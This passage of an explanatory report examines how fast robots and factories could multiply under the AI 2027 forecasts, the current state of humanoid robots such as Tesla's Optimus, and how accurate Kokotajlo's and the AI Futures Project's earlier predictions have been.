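Forethought has no reliable data on how quickly robot costs fall as production grows, so it uses figures from other industries. Production has to double about three times before costs halve across the whole economy. Chemical industries need between one and ten doublings, and computer chips needed only about 0.2. Forethought estimates one to five for robots.

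How fast robot factories multiply depends heavily on how quickly costs fall. If the first doubling takes a year and costs never fall, ten doublings take ten years. They take 5.8 years if costs halve with every five doublings, 4.4 years if costs halve with every three, and two years if costs halve with each doubling.

Forethought extrapolates these curves to robots that double in number every few days or weeks. It argues that this is physically possible because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But reaching that speed would take something like a billionfold increase in robot production, and no industry has a cost record that covers such a range. Robots also need many different inputs. If motors become cheap quickly and factory buildings don't, the buildings will limit how fast robots can multiply.

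### What input–output tables add

Forethought's first method treats manufacturing as a single factory. Input–output tables allow a more careful version, because they record what every industry buys from every other. One entry might give the value of the aluminium that aircraft makers bought, and another the electricity that aluminium smelters used. The US government compiles these tables from surveys of businesses, and other official tables list the buildings and machines each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was correct to within a couple of percentage points.

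Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast physical output could grow if machines did all the work. The essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published online in AI Frontiers, uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries. Today a company has little use for twice as many machines, because it couldn't find people to operate them. The economy therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If factories could also make their own workers, nearly all output could go into growth. Binder finds that output could then double about once a year.

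A made-up economy with a single industry shows how the calculation works. For each $1 of machines it makes in a year, it uses up 40 cents' worth as materials and 5 cents' worth to replace old machines. It also needs 90 cents' worth of machines to produce that dollar. This leaves 55 cents for expansion, so

growth rate = 0.55 ÷ 0.90 = 0.61 a year

Dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the growth rate gives a doubling time of 1.1 years. Binder does the same calculation for hundreds of industries at once, using the mathematician John von Neumann's method to find the mix of industries that grows fastest.

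In a longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds the costs one at a time. These are the results if every plant runs day and night, with normal stops for maintenance:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus more expensive mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
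| Plus construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus goods for people to consume | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

If plants kept to their current hours, the last figure would be three years. Running them day and night, ignoring any costs, raises the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.85, about 40%. This suggests that extra shifts would get well under twice as much out of the existing machines, which is a useful check on Forethought's last factor.

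The assumption of free labour hardly affects the result. Binder replaces this assumption with a $30,000 robot that does the work of a person who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. If robots and computers cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row rises only from 0.9 to 1.5 years, because they make up a small part of everything the economy has to build. The existence of capable robots is the more important assumption. Binder's calculation begins after someone has developed AI and robots that can do nearly any job, and the tables don't estimate when that will be.

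The yearly doubling also applies only to an economy that already has the right industries. Machinery is about 1% of American output, and in the fastest-growing economy it would be 17%. When Binder models the shift to that mix of industries, total output takes several years to double. Electricity takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Robot makers go from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years. At first, physical goods would become more expensive because investors would outbid everyone else for machines and builders. Factories might even hire more people during this period.

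*AI 2027* is more aggressive, with economic growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold. An economy that had been doubling every 20 years would then double in less than eight months. Binder's tables allow such a pace only under nearly ideal conditions, so the story depends on better technology as well as more robots. Superintelligence might well supply that technology. Binder leaves out new inventions and savings from mass production, both of which would speed up growth, and explores some faster production methods in the third part of the series.

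The tables can also hide a bottleneck inside a broad industry. A reader of the series argued that doubling the output of the most advanced computer chips every year might be very hard, no matter how much companies spend. Binder doubted this claim but had not investigated chips in detail.

### What construction delays do to growth

A simple equation shows why delays matter. Let *a* be the amount of new equipment that each unit of existing equipment makes in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. Let *L* be the delay, in years, before new equipment starts work. The capacity that opens today comes from equipment that existed *L* years ago. If the total grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gL), so

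g = a·e^(−gL)

The growth rate *g* appears on both sides of the equation, so the easiest way to solve it is to try values until the two sides are equal. If *a* is 1 and the delay is six months, *g* is 0.70 and the doubling time is 0.99 years. The table gives doubling times in years for several cases.

| Delay | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 years | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
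| 1.5 years | 1.43 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

When *a* is 1, an 18-month delay adds only about nine months to the doubling time, because existing factories keep producing while new ones are built. But delays matter more as robots get better. A tenfold increase in productivity makes growth ten times as fast with no delay, but less than three times as fast with an 18-month delay. Forethought's rule that halving the cost doubles the growth rate therefore holds only when factories open almost immediately.

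Denain and Rivière think that a company with plenty of money can build a factory in six to nine months in China, but that building one elsewhere usually takes two years or more. The average delay is about half the construction time, since the builder buys some materials near the end. That puts *L* at three to five months in China and a year or more in most Western countries.

### From 100,000 robots to a billion

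Forethought reported in 2025 that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Growing from 100,000 to a billion, a 10,000-fold increase, takes 13.3 doublings. If *a* is 1, those doublings take 9.2 years with no delay, 13.1 years with a six-month delay and 19 years with an 18-month delay. If the robots started multiplying in January 2028, they would reach a billion in 2037, 2041 or 2047, respectively.

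A forecast of a much earlier robot economy has to assume a larger starting number of robots, and existing factories are the obvious source. If converted car plants made a million robots a month for one year, the resulting 12 million would need only 6.4 doublings to reach a billion. Robots that had to build their own factories from the beginning, with a six-month delay, would take almost seven years to reach 12 million.

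Falling costs could also bring the date forward. If costs halve after every three doublings, the first doubling takes a year and there are no delays, all 13.3 doublings take 4.6 years. The early doublings are still the slowest, and converting car plants would replace those. For a date around 2030, how fast people can retool car plants and expand their suppliers therefore matters more than how fast robots could eventually copy themselves.

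### Would materials or energy run out?

Metals are unlikely to stop the growth soon. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's calculation, so it can become much more expensive without slowing everything else down. He estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings, as companies turned to poorer ores. This and smaller increases for other ores would lengthen the doubling time by little more than a week. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that superintelligent AI would find new deposits and better ways of processing ore. One reader of the series was more worried about gold and silver, which electronics makers need. Extracting them from ordinary rock would be prohibitively expensive, so manufacturers would have to use much less of both.

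Oil is a more serious limit. Binder estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large, which is only two doublings, would use up most of the remaining oil. There is enough coal to continue for much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. An economy powered by solar panels and batteries would double in about 1.5 years and one powered by nuclear energy in 1.4, compared with 0.9 for fossil fuels at today's costs. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this isn't enough for a reliable supply.

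Power plants also take time to build. In the fourth part of the series, Binder shows that the economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry can reproduce itself. Suppose a solar farm takes two years to generate enough value to pay for another. Growth then can't exceed 0.5 a year, or one doubling every 1.4 years, however quickly the robots could copy themselves.

Powering the robots themselves is a smaller problem. Binder assumes each robot uses about one kilowatt, so a billion would need about a terawatt. By the AI Futures Project's figures, that is roughly three-quarters of current US generating capacity. The mines, steelworks and factories needed to make the robots would also use power.

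### Would people allow it, or want that much?

In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments waive their usual rules because each fears falling behind the other. Binder similarly argues that competition makes regulation difficult in general. If one American state bans the robots, the factories can move to a neighboring one, and if a country bans them, its rivals soon have far more industry and weapons. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival. Even an agreement between the United States and China would have to keep everyone else from buying or developing the machines.

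This is a good reason to doubt that a ban would last forever, but it is less convincing about the first few years, because factories can't move as easily as Binder suggests. A robot economy needs advanced chips and leading AI systems, which only a few companies can supply, so a few governments could hold it back for a while by controlling the supply. Ordinary rules can cause delays too. In the growth model, a permit that adds a year to the average delay has the same effect as an extra year of construction. With *a* at 1, raising the average delay from six months to 18 moves the billionth robot from 2041 to 2047.

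Some economists would expect demand to run out first, and a reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a new car every other day. Binder's essay suggests that demand wouldn't limit growth for several years, because giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, growth would depend on what the factories' owners wanted, and governments in an arms race might want much more output.

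Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This argument holds for tasks most people can learn. If the remaining task needs a rare skill, such as repairing the machines that make advanced chips, most of those workers couldn't help for years.

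Binder accepts that companies will need time to adopt the technology, but he calls a few years of delay a "rounding error", because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen, but a few years' delay would make the race ending's factory forecast wrong.

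## How close are robots and factories to running without people?

Binder's calculation begins once robots can do nearly any job. In late 2026 they can't, and people still do most factory work. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, collects the standard statistics. Its *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026) gives a world average of 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one robot for every 66 people. South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066 per 10,000, and its factories still employ about nine people per robot.

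An industrial robot is usually an arm fixed in one place that repeats movements an engineer has programmed. About 5 million were in use in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, about a third more than in 2025. If installations doubled every year, they would reach 16 times the 2025 level by then. The IFR extrapolates from ordinary demand, so its forecast doesn't refute *AI 2027*, but its figures don't look like the start of an industrial explosion.

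### What people do in a "lights-out" factory

A lights-out factory can run with no workers on the floor, so it doesn't need lighting. The Japanese company FANUC has run one since 2001 in which robots help make more robots, and it can work unattended for up to about 30 days. It only partly resembles the self-reproducing factory in the forecasts, because FANUC buys its chips and many of its gearboxes from other companies, and people still design the products, program the machines and repair them.

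In most such factories, only some stages run without people. A machine tool may cut metal all night from a stack of blanks that someone loaded in the evening. This works because the parts are rigid and a clamp holds each one in exactly the same position. Robots do nearly all the welding and painting of car bodies for the same reason. People do most of the final assembly, which involves threading cables through gaps and pressing soft seals into place. In 2018, a Tesla robot meant to lay fluffy mats on battery packs kept failing to pick them up. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, admitted that year that Tesla had automated too much.

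Switching a line from one product to another, called a changeover, also takes people. They swap the clamps and cutting tools, make a few trial pieces and adjust the machines until the pieces are right. A plant that makes the same screw all year may need hardly any changeovers, while a plant that makes spare parts may need several a day.

Repairs are even harder, because few breakdowns are alike. If a factory has 500 machines and each breaks down once every 2,000 working hours, something breaks every four hours on average. Someone then has to find the cause, reach into a cramped space and perhaps loosen a rusted bolt. As a factory automates its routine work, more of the work left for people is the kind that robots do worst.

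### What humanoid robots are doing

Humanoid robots are meant to do that remaining work because they could in principle use the same tools and spaces as people. No exact count of them exists. For 2025, the IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold for professional use, while the consultancy Omdia estimated 13,000 shipments of humanoids of all kinds, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026).

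The counts for the first half of 2026 differ even more. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 and Counterpoint Research just over 22,000, as ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The head of another Chinese industry body put the figure above 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026). One source of disagreement is what to count. The Chinese company Unitree objects to its rival Agibot counting robots that have a human-like torso but move on wheels.

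Shipments are growing fast by any of these counts. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) notes that Smart Analytics Global's figure was 3.7 times as high as a year earlier. By Counterpoint's count, companies shipped about 3,700 humanoids a month. If shipments kept growing 3.7-fold a year from that level, they would reach a million a month in mid-2030, about a year and a half after the date in the race ending. Market analysts expect much slower growth: Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million shipments for all of 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million.

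Few of the robots shipped so far do productive work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Producing data and research | 27% |
| Guiding visitors in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

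Manufacturing and logistics together account for fewer than 4,000 robots. Smart Analytics Global puts the share for "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%. Both figures may be right, because a shopping centre that pays for a dancing robot is a commercial customer.

A video of a robot at work is weak evidence of what it can do for a customer, because the company chooses the task and the room and can show its best attempt. Sometimes a person is controlling the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. Such a demonstration tests the robot's body but provides little evidence about its AI. *Tesla Aktie*, an article for German investors, recounts that when Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, fell over backwards at a Miami event in December 2025, its hand movements started a debate about whether it was being teleoperated. The IFR's release on service robots, reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global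 Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), concludes that most current uses of humanoids are specialized and often require teleoperation. It also finds no strong business case for them yet, particularly in industry.

Paid work is better evidence because the customer can measure the result. An IFR official told Reuters that carmakers were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants", according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. In one of the longest pilots, a robot from the American company Figure worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for eleven months and contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles, La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports. Figure says the robot mainly loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture, three every 84 seconds, with a target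 of placing more than 99% of them correctly.

A robot with a 99% success rate still makes frequent mistakes. If it handles a part about every 28 seconds, it makes a mistake about every 47 minutes, so someone has to be nearby. But if each mistake takes two minutes to fix, one person could look after 20 such robots. A factory can therefore need people at all times and still need far fewer of them. The success rate falls sharply when a task has many steps that must all go right. A robot that must complete 100 steps in a row, with a 99% chance of success at each, finishes without a mistake only 37% of the time.

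### Tesla's targets and its deliveries

Tesla has done a small version of the factory conversion that *AI 2027* relies on. It stopped making Model S and Model X cars in early May 2026, cleared the old line in 46 days and was making robots there within six months, which is at the fast end of Denain and Rivière's range of six to ten months. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that most of the equipment for making a million robots a year was already in the factory by October.

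*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that Tesla made several hundred robots a week in August, up from a few dozen in the spring. That is a few percent of the line's intended capacity of a million a year, or about 19,000 a week. Making a robot that works turned out to be harder than converting the building. The same report describes fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers who couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes.

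Tesla hasn't published how many robots it has built, so the comparison below relies partly on outside estimates.

| Target | When Tesla or Musk set it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robots built in 2025 | January 2025 | Musk spoke of "several hundred" in January 2026; Omdia's range for shipments is 150 to 500 |
| Thousands at work in Tesla's and partners' factories by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Most robots used for testing, training and data in September |
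| First commercial deliveries by 2027 | January 2026 | None yet; now expected in late 2027 |
| 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | October 2026 | Several hundred a week in August |

IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* reports the promise of 10,000 robots and Musk's later figure of "several hundred". *20 bin dolarlık gelecek*, a Turkish news report from Yeniçağ, describes the plan for thousands of working robots. If Omdia is right, Tesla missed its 2025 target by at least 95%.

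The late 2027 target of 20,000 robots a week, or about 87,000 a month, is close to the AI Futures Project's schedule, which has about 100,000 a month in early 2028 in its slowdown ending. But Musk allowed for some delay, telling analysts that reaching that rate would take "at least a year, perhaps a little more", according to Tesla Mag's *Optimus*. At the annual meeting on 3 December, he said he expected a useful robot made at scale around the last quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

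Meeting the production target wouldn't by itself create an automated workforce. In September, the robots in Tesla's factories worked only in supervised areas, on specific tasks that people had programmed. Tesla plans to sell a different version from the one it was building then, and that version has to pass stricter durability tests.

### What goes into one robot

An Optimus has roughly 10,000 different parts. Carmakers can buy most of what they need from an established network of suppliers, but Musk says no such network exists for humanoids. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla considers this the main reason Optimus is harder to scale up than anything it has made before.

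The actuator that moves a robot's knee or elbow contains an electric motor, a precision reducer or similar mechanism, bearings, and position sensors. The reducer's gear teeth must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre. To make its own reducers, a robot factory would need special steel, furnaces to harden it, and grinding machines more precise than the gears. The grinding machines contain precise screws and bearings, which other machines have to make.

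Each motor also needs strong permanent magnets, usually made from neodymium, iron and boron. Chemists separate the neodymium from a dozen or so very similar metals. Manufacturers then press the alloy powder in a magnetic field, bake it and grind it to shape. China makes around nine-tenths of these magnets, and in April 2025 Musk said Chinese export controls were affecting Optimus. If each robot needs three kilograms, the 12 million robots a year in the race ending would need 36,000 tons a year. World production is in the low hundreds of thousands of tons, so robot makers would compete with makers of electric cars and wind turbines for a noticeable share of it.

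The third version of Tesla's robot hand has 22 degrees of freedom, meaning it can move in 22 independent ways, compared with 27 for a human hand. Motors in the forearm pull tendons that bend the fingers. This keeps the fingers slim, but tendons can stretch and wear, and the fingers hit things all day. In Figure's project at BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other part.

Batteries are easier, because a huge industry already makes them for electric cars. Twelve million robots with two kilowatt-hours each would need 24 gigawatt-hours of battery capacity, roughly as much as 400,000 electric cars. A self-reproducing factory would still have to refine lithium, nickel or iron compounds, and graphite.

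Chips are the hardest part to make. Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip into Optimus around April 2027. The most advanced chip factories need lithography machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes them. ASML depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss and on thousands of other suppliers. Tesla and SpaceX are building a chip plant in Texas, but it would still have to buy its machines from other companies.

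A robot economy doesn't need to do all of this in one place. It could buy chips from Taiwan for years, because they are light and easy to ship. But it would still depend on the people in those chip factories, and it couldn't grow faster than they could supply it for long. A factory that assembles robots from purchased parts therefore reproduces only the last and easiest stage of its own production.

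### Why hands are so hard to train

Musk and other Tesla executives say the hand is the hardest part of Optimus to get right. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the whole approach is wrong. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that nobody has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s.

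Brooks's main objection is about touch. The skin on the palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. With them we sense when a glass is starting to slip, and we tighten our grip before we notice. Figure and Tesla were training their robots largely on videos of people's hands, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. A person couldn't learn from such videos how much force it takes to open a stuck jar.

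Brooks accepts that learning from huge amounts of data worked for speech, images and text. But he points out that engineers had first learned how to record and process those signals. Speech recognition, for example, built on decades of research by telephone companies into which parts of a sound people need to hear to understand it. No comparable tradition exists for touch, so he doubts that companies are even collecting the right data.

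The data they do collect is scarce. Language models learned from text that billions of people had already written, but hardly anyone had a reason to record the forces in their fingers. Companies therefore pay people to steer robots through a task hundreds of times. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guesses that robots trained this way can place things to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is precise enough to fold a towel but far too imprecise to thread a needle.

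Simulation offers practically unlimited practice, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. This has worked well for walking. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. To prepare the hand for reality, the team kept changing the simulated friction, weights and sizes, so that the real world would be one more variation. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time from simpler scrambles, which take 15 rotations to undo, and 20% of the time from the hardest ones, which take 26. A rubber seal or a tangled cable is much harder to simulate than a rigid cube, because small errors in friction or stiffness can change the outcome completely.

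### Has Brooks already been proved wrong?

In September 2025 Brooks predicted that it would take more than a decade for anyone to make money from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said the problem was "a few years away". Results since then are somewhat at odds with Brooks's prediction, but less than the headlines suggest.

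Much of the progress comes from robot foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many tasks and often on many kinds of robot. They take in camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and produce movements. In November 2025 the American start-up Physical Intelligence reported that a robot running its model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and had folded unfamiliar laundry for over two hours in a home it had never seen. The model had practised on its own and learned from its mistakes, which more than doubled its pace on some of the hardest tasks. Holson had proposed testing humanoids on household tasks that any eight-year-old can do. Physical Intelligence later got robots to do several of them, after training for each one separately.

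Those robots had cameras and simple two-fingered grippers, with no sense of touch in the fingertips. Their success is evidence against Brooks's claim that useful dexterity needs touch, but it supports his doubts about human-like hands, since the robots worked without them.

Factory results are similar. Kommersant's *IFR* reports that a robot at the Chinese battery maker CATL plugs in connectors with over 99% accuracy and has completely replaced manual work at that step. It also reports Figure's claim that several of its robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours without an operator stepping in. Plugging in a connector takes at least minimal dexterity, so Brooks's prediction has already failed if CATL's robot costs less than the workers it replaced, which hasn't been shown publicly. These results don't refute his broader claim that humanoids won't soon be able to step into just any manual job,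 because each robot did one task in a place prepared for it.

Brooks has an interest in the argument too, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money. One of his objections may soon weaken, because Tesla plans an "Optimus Academy" in which 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks and send back data. If 10,000 robots practised for 20 hours a day, they would collect 200,000 hours of experience daily. Within two days, they would match the 270,000-hour training set that Generalist, another robotics company, announced in November 2025. We won't know whether so much practice can make up for missing touch until it is tried. At 500 robots a week, Tesla would need about five months to build the first 10,000.

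Brooks also doubts that robots can become drastically cheaper. In an interview quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he says that machines carrying real loads can't shrink the way computer chips did, and guesses that their size and price might fall by a factor of four, or two halvings. Forethought's path to robots that double in number within days needs many more halvings, so if Brooks is even roughly right, robot growth would level off long before reaching that rate. Unitree already sells a small humanoid for about $16,000, but it can't lift much.

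### Must deployment be slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the best-known case that even very capable AI will spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building a product with it, and the long period in which people and organizations change how they work. In one of their examples, factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, because a system has to be reliable as well as capable.

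The humanoid robots of 2026 fit this account well. Robots that can do a task in a video are still far from repeating it every 28 seconds for a year, and Tesla is spending 2026 making its robots more reliable.

The AI Futures Project's side replies that these delays reflect how fast people can think and organize. An AI much better than any engineer could redesign a plant in days and direct human workers until robots were dexterous enough. It could also change products so that a simple gripper can assemble them, as engineers have done since the first industrial robots. For example, it could replace a cable that needs fingers to thread it with a rigid part that snaps into place. Replacing a fleet of old machines is expensive, but owners would scrap them early if the new ones earned enough.

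The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a joint essay in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it reaches something like strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not behave like one if it were deployed in the next decade. Evidence about today's robots therefore can't settle how fast factories would change under superintelligent managers, but it does show which delays those managers would face at the start.

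Some of those delays have little to do with intelligence. Suppose a robot hand has to last 10,000 hours. Running one continuously for that long takes 14 months. Running 100 hands for 100 hours each gives the same total in about four days, but it doesn't reveal what wears out after a year. Engineers can shorten the test by making the hand work faster or carry heavier loads, and a superintelligence could presumably predict wear far better than engineers can. But some grease dries out and some plastics crack only with age. If a company skips the long test and ships a million robots with a weak tendon, it could have to repair them all, and in late 2026 people would have to do the repairs.

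## How accurate have the authors of the 2027 forecasts been so far?

Nobody can score the main claims of the 2027 forecasts yet because their dates haven't arrived, but the forecasters have made other predictions that people can check. Kokotajlo published a story about the next five years of AI in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" both contain claims about 2025 and 2026, and Lifland has competed in forecasting tournaments for years. The published forecasts have mostly been accurate about software and revenue, and less accurate about politics and chip factories.

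### What Kokotajlo got right and wrong in 2021

In "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo told one plausible story for each year from 2022 to 2026. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which continued whatever text a user typed but had no training in conversation. He asked what developers would obviously try next. In his story, they retrain a text predictor to chat, then have it write notes to itself and search the web before answering. Later they have several copies work together and check one another, in teams that Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies" and developers now call agent frameworks.

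Much of this happened about when he expected. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) goes through the essay with him and calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". He predicted that by 2023 revenue would cover the cost of training a model within a year or so. By the end of that year, OpenAI was taking in more than $2 billion a year, and training a leading model cost more than $100 million. He expected companies in 2025 to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering, which is roughly what happened. He also predicted the fight over American restrictions on chip sales to China, though it began in 2022, two years earlier than he expected.

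Kokotajlo's biggest miss was about propaganda. He expected political groups to use AI for persuasion and censorship so heavily that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of online services. The internet didn't split in two. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several smaller networks have a clear political leaning, but AI had little to do with these changes. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong, though he thinks hidden influence is too hard to measure for him to be sure.

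He was right that AI agents would arrive but wrong about how companies would make them. He expected developers to train language models on video games and on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but they used mathematics, coding and web-research problems instead. He says he hadn't worked out how expensive it would be for models to process video, or how little extra revenue a game-playing chatbot would bring in.

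Some of his forecasts were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly in 2026, but he says the number is already in the billions.

### How many of the 2021 predictions came true?

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged each one. These are the results, with the totals corrected, because the original post added up two of its columns wrongly:

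| Year | Predictions judged | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Kokotajlo's predictions were completely right 54% of the time and clearly wrong 20%. The share that were completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for more distant years. He did better on technical claims than on social ones, and the grader thought he had generally underestimated AI's capabilities.

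The grader spent about an hour on the judgements and relied mostly on intuition. He changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, so the grading isn't fully independent. It also isn't very precise, because reasonable people disagree about individual items. The grader counted Kokotajlo's claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among his most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss. The grader thought Kokotajlo was wrong to predict that the hype would fade in 2024, but a commenter thought he was exactly right. If a stricter grader moved five of the 19 successes into the middle column, the share completely right would drop to 40%.

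### What would an informed person have predicted anyway?

Many of these predictions were not hard to make for someone who followed AI closely in August 2021. GPT-3 was a year old, GitHub had just released a preview of an AI coding assistant, and the United States had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. Kokotajlo noted soon after publishing that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users. An informed person could have predicted better chatbots and growing hype, and "the hype is building" is one of the 35 predictions.

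The grader tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 2 meant that experts already agreed on it, a 3 meant that it was speculative but followed a trend, and a 5 meant that there was no trend to go on. The grader gave 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for a partly correct one, then multiplied the points by the difficulty. Kokotajlo's average was 1.43 before this multiplication and 3.37 after it. (The table above implies 1.34 rather than 1.43, so the published averages may contain a small mistake too.)

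Dividing the second average by the first gives the typical difficulty of the predictions that earned him his points:

3.37 ÷ 1.43 = 2.4

So most of his credit came from claims somewhere between expert consensus and a sensible extension of a trend. The 19 correct predictions are therefore less impressive than they may sound, though the grader rated their difficulty in 2025, when hindsight may have made the events seem more obvious than they were.

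The harder predictions are better evidence of skill. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A commenter proposed comparing this with Grok-2, a 2024 model whose training used 3×10²⁵. Kokotajlo also predicted that chatbots would become agents by writing notes to themselves, which few people were describing in 2021. He got the order of these steps right and the years nearly right, though he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

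Nobody can say how much better he did than his peers, because no comparable person answered the same 35 questions in 2021. Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader could mistake the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. That seems about right for its predictions about technology but too generous for those about politics.

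### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its scenario against what had happened in 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace multiplier, where 1x means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5x means half as fast.

SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real programming problems, is a simple example. The best score was 72% when the team made its forecast, and the team predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. If every percentage point counts equally, then

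pace = actual gain ÷ predicted gain = (74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 0.19x

AI was improving at less than a fifth of the predicted pace on this test. Even at the end of 2025 the best score was only 81%. Other predictions did much better:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year in late 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
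| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| AI agents impress people but are unreliable and struggle to find users | Broadly correct, though coding agents may have been more reliable than expected |

The team concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. It calculated this figure by averaging within each category and then across the categories. A plain average over all 15 numerical predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. The median of the 15 is 84%.

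The choice of average can change the grade. Suppose the seven computing predictions all score 1x, and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, all score 0.5x. The plain average is 0.73x, but the average of the five category averages is 0.6x. The AI Futures Project prefers the category average because it cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies own. That reason is sensible, and the category average also gave the team a worse grade than the plain average would have.

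The team turns the grade into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. The start of 2027 was 21 months away when *AI 2027* came out. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves that point in the scenario to December 2027. By the same method, superintelligence moves from December 2027 to about May 2029. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario AI speeds up AI research.

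### The two predictions that matter most

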